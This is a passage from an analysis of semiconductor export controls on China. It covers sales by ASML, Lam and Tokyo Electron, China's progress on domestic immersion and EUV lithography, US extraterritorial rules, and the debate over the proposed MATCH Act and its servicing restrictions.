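American firms also kept selling to companies that Washington had not yet listed. Lam's sales to companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024. Those companies provided 20 percent of 2024 revenue at two of the American firms and 19 percent at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. Much of the apparent difference between American and allied firms depends on when the United States listed each customer.

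China's share of a firm's revenue can fall even when its sales to China do not. If total revenue grows by half while Chinese revenue stays the same, a 30 percent share drops to 20 percent. ASML made its forecast for 2026 in a year when demand for AI chips drove quarterly sales to a record. Sales figures also do not show which chips a machine makes, or what China would have bought without controls.

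### What Chinese factories made

In late August 2023, days before the Dutch order took effect, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The phone embarrassed Washington, whose October 2022 rules were meant to stop such production. It is little evidence of how well the Dutch and Japanese rules worked, because SMIC must have installed the machines it used before those rules could have affected production.

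The chip shows that a factory can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV lithography. CSIS says that SMIC also received significant technical advice from abroad, which controls on listed machines would not have stopped.

The House committee found that Chinese capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020, and that production at 7 nanometres appeared inefficient. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, though one outside analysis put output of its best model alone at 800,000. Even the higher estimate is far below the more than 14 million AI chips that the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States that year. Chinese output was limited by lithography and also by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

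### China's own machines

In October 2025, the committee wrote that China had not produced a commercially viable immersion machine. On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing one. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), ChinaTechNews's account of the report, the first customers were SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent that day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

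The planned numbers were small, at roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (James, 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*). By comparison, the House committee's figures imply that ASML sold China about 250 lithography machines of all types in 2024. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described the Chinese programme as moving towards "limited commercial deployment".

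Quality is harder to judge. Immersion machines can print 28-nanometre-class features in a single exposure and reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning if their overlay is good enough. In *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, James (2026) reported a projection that China would not complete a viable machine for 7-nanometre chips until 2038. James also reported that Chinese suppliers had less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. The 2038 date deserves some caution because events quickly overtook the earlier forecast.

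Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has also advanced. It had only a prototype of a dry argon fluoride machine when the three governments reached their understanding. In November 2026 it said that its chipmaking machines were moving into volume production and that more than 90 percent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage measures independence from foreign suppliers and doesn't show how finely the machines print.

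EUV remains much further off for China. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compared China's work with ASML's in 2004, some fifteen years before chipmakers began mass production with EUV.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML has long argued that restrictions encourage China to build its own machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated the warning in October 2026 about the MATCH Act, the US bill that would widen the restrictions. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported his remarks alongside a Chinese industry figure's prediction that domestic lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Both ASML and Beijing want fewer controls, but their argument is plausible. A factory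 that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk production on an untested Chinese machine. Without that option, the factory buys from the Chinese manufacturer and helps it find and fix faults.

China's effort to make its own chipmaking equipment began long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and the state's main chip fund raised about $52 billion in its 2014 and 2019 rounds. The House committee adds that China's equipment makers may already have as much money as they can use. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, though they may still have affected its pace.

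The market data are also inconclusive. Chinese equipment makers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to the committee, which drew on CSIS's 2024 study *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and one other work. Their world share rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. Most of that period came before the October 2022 rules, and most of the growth was outside lithography. Foreign firms were not losing the Chinese market as a whole. CSIS, citing the same study, notes that ASML's equipment sales grew faster in China than elsewhere between 2016 and 2024.

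In its recommendations, the committee concedes part of ASML's argument. It says that equipment makers need customers and their engineers' feedback, and that narrow controls let Chinese firms replace foreign machines one type at a time. It recommends restricting far more equipment, so that China would have to replace everything at once. That might slow China more, but it would also give every Chinese factory a reason to buy domestic machines. On the present evidence, controls have probably increased demand for Chinese equipment while keeping the best foreign machines out of reach.

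### The allegation about an EUV machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

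The United States published no evidence, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any. ASML has a strong practical objection, which is that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so a buyer would struggle to move one secretly and would find it even harder to run without the company's help. Anonymous US officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment. Smaller items would be easier to hide than a whole machine, but ASML denied that accusation too, and the officials declined to provide evidence.

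## Later tightening, and the dispute over who decides

After 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added more machines to their control lists. The United States also claimed extraterritorial control, meaning the power to license some machines that Dutch and Japanese firms make and ship abroad. The claim started a dispute over which government decides whether a Dutch machine may go to China.

### How American law reaches a foreign machine

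One of the two legal tools the United States uses to control exports of foreign-made machines is the de minimis rule, which depends on what a machine contains. The exporter divides the value of the controlled American parts by the price of the machine, and for most goods going to China, US control begins above 25 percent. A $60 million machine with $9 million of such parts comes to 15 percent, so it falls outside the ordinary rule. If Washington sets the threshold at zero, a single controlled part brings the machine under US control.

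The foreign direct product rule applies to items based on how they were made. Its basic form covers goods made directly from American technology or software, or made in a plant whose main equipment was. Some versions also cover a machine that contains a chip made that way. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools and nearly every modern machine contains chips, so these versions can cover a machine that has no American parts.

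A foreign firm that ignores these rules risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers. That threat is serious for ASML, which gets light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

### Two older immersion machines

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first rule to apply a zero threshold for American content to ASML's immersion machines. The rule took effect a month later and covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch order had left out because of their overlay. ASML then needed an American licence to ship them from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory making advanced chips.

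The newest immersion machines were already on the Dutch export control list, so the US government had to ask for shipments to be limited. When the Dutch government partly revoked one of ASML's licences around the end of 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked the company to cancel some of the shipments.

The Dutch government took over the licensing of the two older models on 7 September 2024. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," said the trade minister, Reinette Klever, in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Section 734.4(a)(3) of the US export regulations exempted machines from the zero threshold if the exporting country had put them on its own control list, so the threshold no longer applied to the two models once the Dutch had listed them. In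 its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML confirmed that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government.

| Chinese buyer of an NXT:1980i | Before 7 September 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factory making advanced chips | US licence | Dutch licence |
| Factory making only older chips | No licence | Dutch licence |

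The measure formally tightened the controls by extending the licence requirement to sales to factories making older chips, but it probably changed who decided on sales more than what China could buy. The Dutch government said it would judge each application on its merits and that the measure was not a ban. ASML called it a "technical change" with no expected effect on its finances, which suggests it expected to keep most of these sales.

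In *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, Tom's Hardware said that sales to advanced factories could even become easier if the Dutch proved more lenient than the Americans, but it did not expect The Hague to approve sales that Washington had refused. Neither government publishes its individual licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot easily check.

### The American rule of December 2024 and the allied updates

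On 2 December 2024 the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. One provision covered certain types of machine going to China from anywhere in the world, and another covered a wider range of equipment going to selected Chinese companies on the Entity List. A machine could fall under either provision if it contained even one chip made with American technology.

The bureau exempted exports from about thirty countries whose controls it treated as comparable, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption depended on where a shipment started, not on the firm's nationality. A Japanese firm could ship a machine from Japan under Japanese rules but might need an American licence to ship the same machine from a plant in Malaysia. This made it harder to escape controls by moving production, as Japanese chemical firms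 had done in 2019.

The exemption left the Netherlands and Japan in charge of exports from their own territory, and both soon extended their control lists. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for certain measuring and inspection machines, which took effect on 1 April. On 31 January Japan published draft rules that added about a dozen items, including advanced chips, some lithography equipment and coolers for quantum computers, and the changes took effect that May.

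These updates narrowed the differences between the lists. But neither country announced a general control on sales of unlisted machines to advanced Chinese factories, or on repairs there. Those are the main gaps the MATCH Act addresses.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) asks allies for two kinds of control:

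- **Certain machines, for almost any buyer in China.** These include every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", cobalt deposition machines, machines that etch at very low temperatures, and machines that make the vertical connections between stacked chips. Officials would add any other machine that China cannot make in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's.
- **Almost any equipment or part, for certain factories.** These are factories making advanced chips, along with all plants belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment.

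Allies would have to refuse licences for both and for servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate.

Under current rules, a 28-nanometre plant owned by SMIC can buy an NXT:1980i if the Dutch government grants a licence, and can buy an unlisted Japanese machine without one. Under the bill as introduced, it could buy neither, and it would lose the manufacturer's help with the machines it already has.

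The allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt these controls or others with the same practical effect. Otherwise, US officials would have to impose the controls themselves, using a zero de minimis threshold and the foreign direct product rule. The officials could also restrict what foreign manufacturers do with essential American components. An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted, much as the Dutch did for two models in September 2024.

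Under the House text, if, for example, Japan complied but the Netherlands did not, the extra export restrictions would apply only to the Netherlands, but the servicing rule would apply to equipment from both countries. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, avoids this by having each country assessed separately. It also calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and directs officials to consider positive incentives.

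Baumgartner then offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on 22 April.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
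| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |

The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline would be hard to meet even for a willing government. After the January 2023 talks ended, Japan took 177 days to bring its new list into force and the Netherlands took 217, and the Act requires more than a list. The substitute's 240-day deadline would have given both countries enough time to bring their 2023 lists into force.

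The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

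Faisal describes a compromise that differs from all three texts. Allies would again have 150 days, but ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. These terms are less certain than those of the published bills because congressional leaders had not yet released the defence package. On 7 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was about to travel to Washington at the last minute to oppose the measure (The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026)).

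### Are the allies' controls already adequate?

The bill's sponsors say they are not. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, says the bill would close an "allied gap". The best evidence of this gap is that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to Chinese companies on American restricted lists while American firms sold less to the same companies. Three years of diplomacy had produced longer lists but not stopped that trade. The sponsors can also argue that the bill treats firms equally, since it would tighten the rules for American machines too.

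The Dutch government can answer that it has tightened its controls repeatedly since 2019 and can refuse a licence whenever a buyer worries it. The disagreement over immersion machines is therefore mostly about how officials use their powers, because the Dutch want to judge each sale and the sponsors want a rule that leaves officials little discretion.

That answer does not work for unlisted machines, because Dutch officials never see those sales. The sponsors' case is strongest for these machines, and it concerns Japan at least as much as the Netherlands. Japan already lists nearly all immersion machines, so the bill would add less to its lithography controls. But Tokyo Electron sells many deposition and etching machines and relies heavily on Chinese customers.

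The Japanese government's position on the bill is harder to establish than the Dutch one. Its best argument against the bill would be that it already restricts exports of more types of machine than the Netherlands does, to all destinations, and that a complete cut-off would expose it to Chinese retaliation. It would also have reason to resist the bill's form, because it insisted in 2023 that its controls were its own decision.

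### Should servicing stop?

Licence requirements for new machines don't affect the hundreds that Chinese factories already own, but those machines would deteriorate without servicing. Stopping that servicing is therefore the bill's most powerful measure for limiting China's production soon.

ASML would bear much of the cost. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the bill could reduce the company's revenue by 10 percent and, in the worst case, eliminate up to half its income from servicing existing immersion machines (Pascoe, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, 2026). Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that he hoped American politicians would see after the midterm elections that the bill was a bad idea (Nieuws.nl, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026).

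ASML's broader argument, that restrictions encourage China to build its own machines, is most persuasive for servicing. A factory that loses the manufacturer's engineers has to train its own and find Chinese suppliers for spare parts, and those skills would also help China build new machines. A ban would also end the service visits that let ASML see where its machines are and what condition they are in. But Chinese firms would need time to learn, and the sponsors may think that a few years of lower Chinese output justify these drawbacks.

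The reported compromise would let some servicing continue, with American officials deciding how much. This could be far better for ASML than a ban, but it would not resolve the Dutch government's central objection, because Dutch engineers would need US permission to repair machines made in the Netherlands.

### Does pressure weaken later cooperation?

The Dutch government told Politico in November that the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). It objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November the lower house of parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob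 Jetten announced on 4 December that the cabinet would send Congress its own letter, with Europe acting together (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

The appeal to sovereignty has a practical basis. Export controls depend on officials who investigate suspicious buyers, share what they learn and watch for new ways around the rules, and a government acting under threat may do only what the law requires. A zero threshold for American content also gives foreign firms a reason to replace American parts, although doing so would be largely futile under a rule that covers any machine containing a chip.

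The MATCH Act's sponsors can point to earlier cases in which American pressure worked, but these are only partial evidence that the act would work. The Netherlands never renewed the EUV licence after the American campaign of 2019, and it listed the two older immersion machines ten months after Washington claimed control over them. The Dutch and Japanese governments also extended their lists soon after the December 2024 rule. In those cases, the United States left its allies room to present the outcome as their own decision. A law with a public deadline and a threat would make that much harder.

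The European Union could respond under two existing laws. Its anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European firms from complying with foreign laws that the EU has listed. Adding the MATCH Act to that list would force ASML to break either American or European law, and neither measure would replace the American parts ASML needs. Countermeasures are therefore more useful to Europe as a bargaining threat than as protection for the company.

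Beijing has long objected to what it calls American "long-arm jurisdiction". Its best case resembles the Dutch argument that the United States has no right to decide what two other countries trade with each other. Chinese experts quoted by Zhang said American pressure had put ASML in a strategic dilemma. China has an interest in dividing the allies, and its own conduct weakens its objection. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It suspended the rule a month later under a truce with Washington, but had shown that it could use its own de minimis rule against firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.
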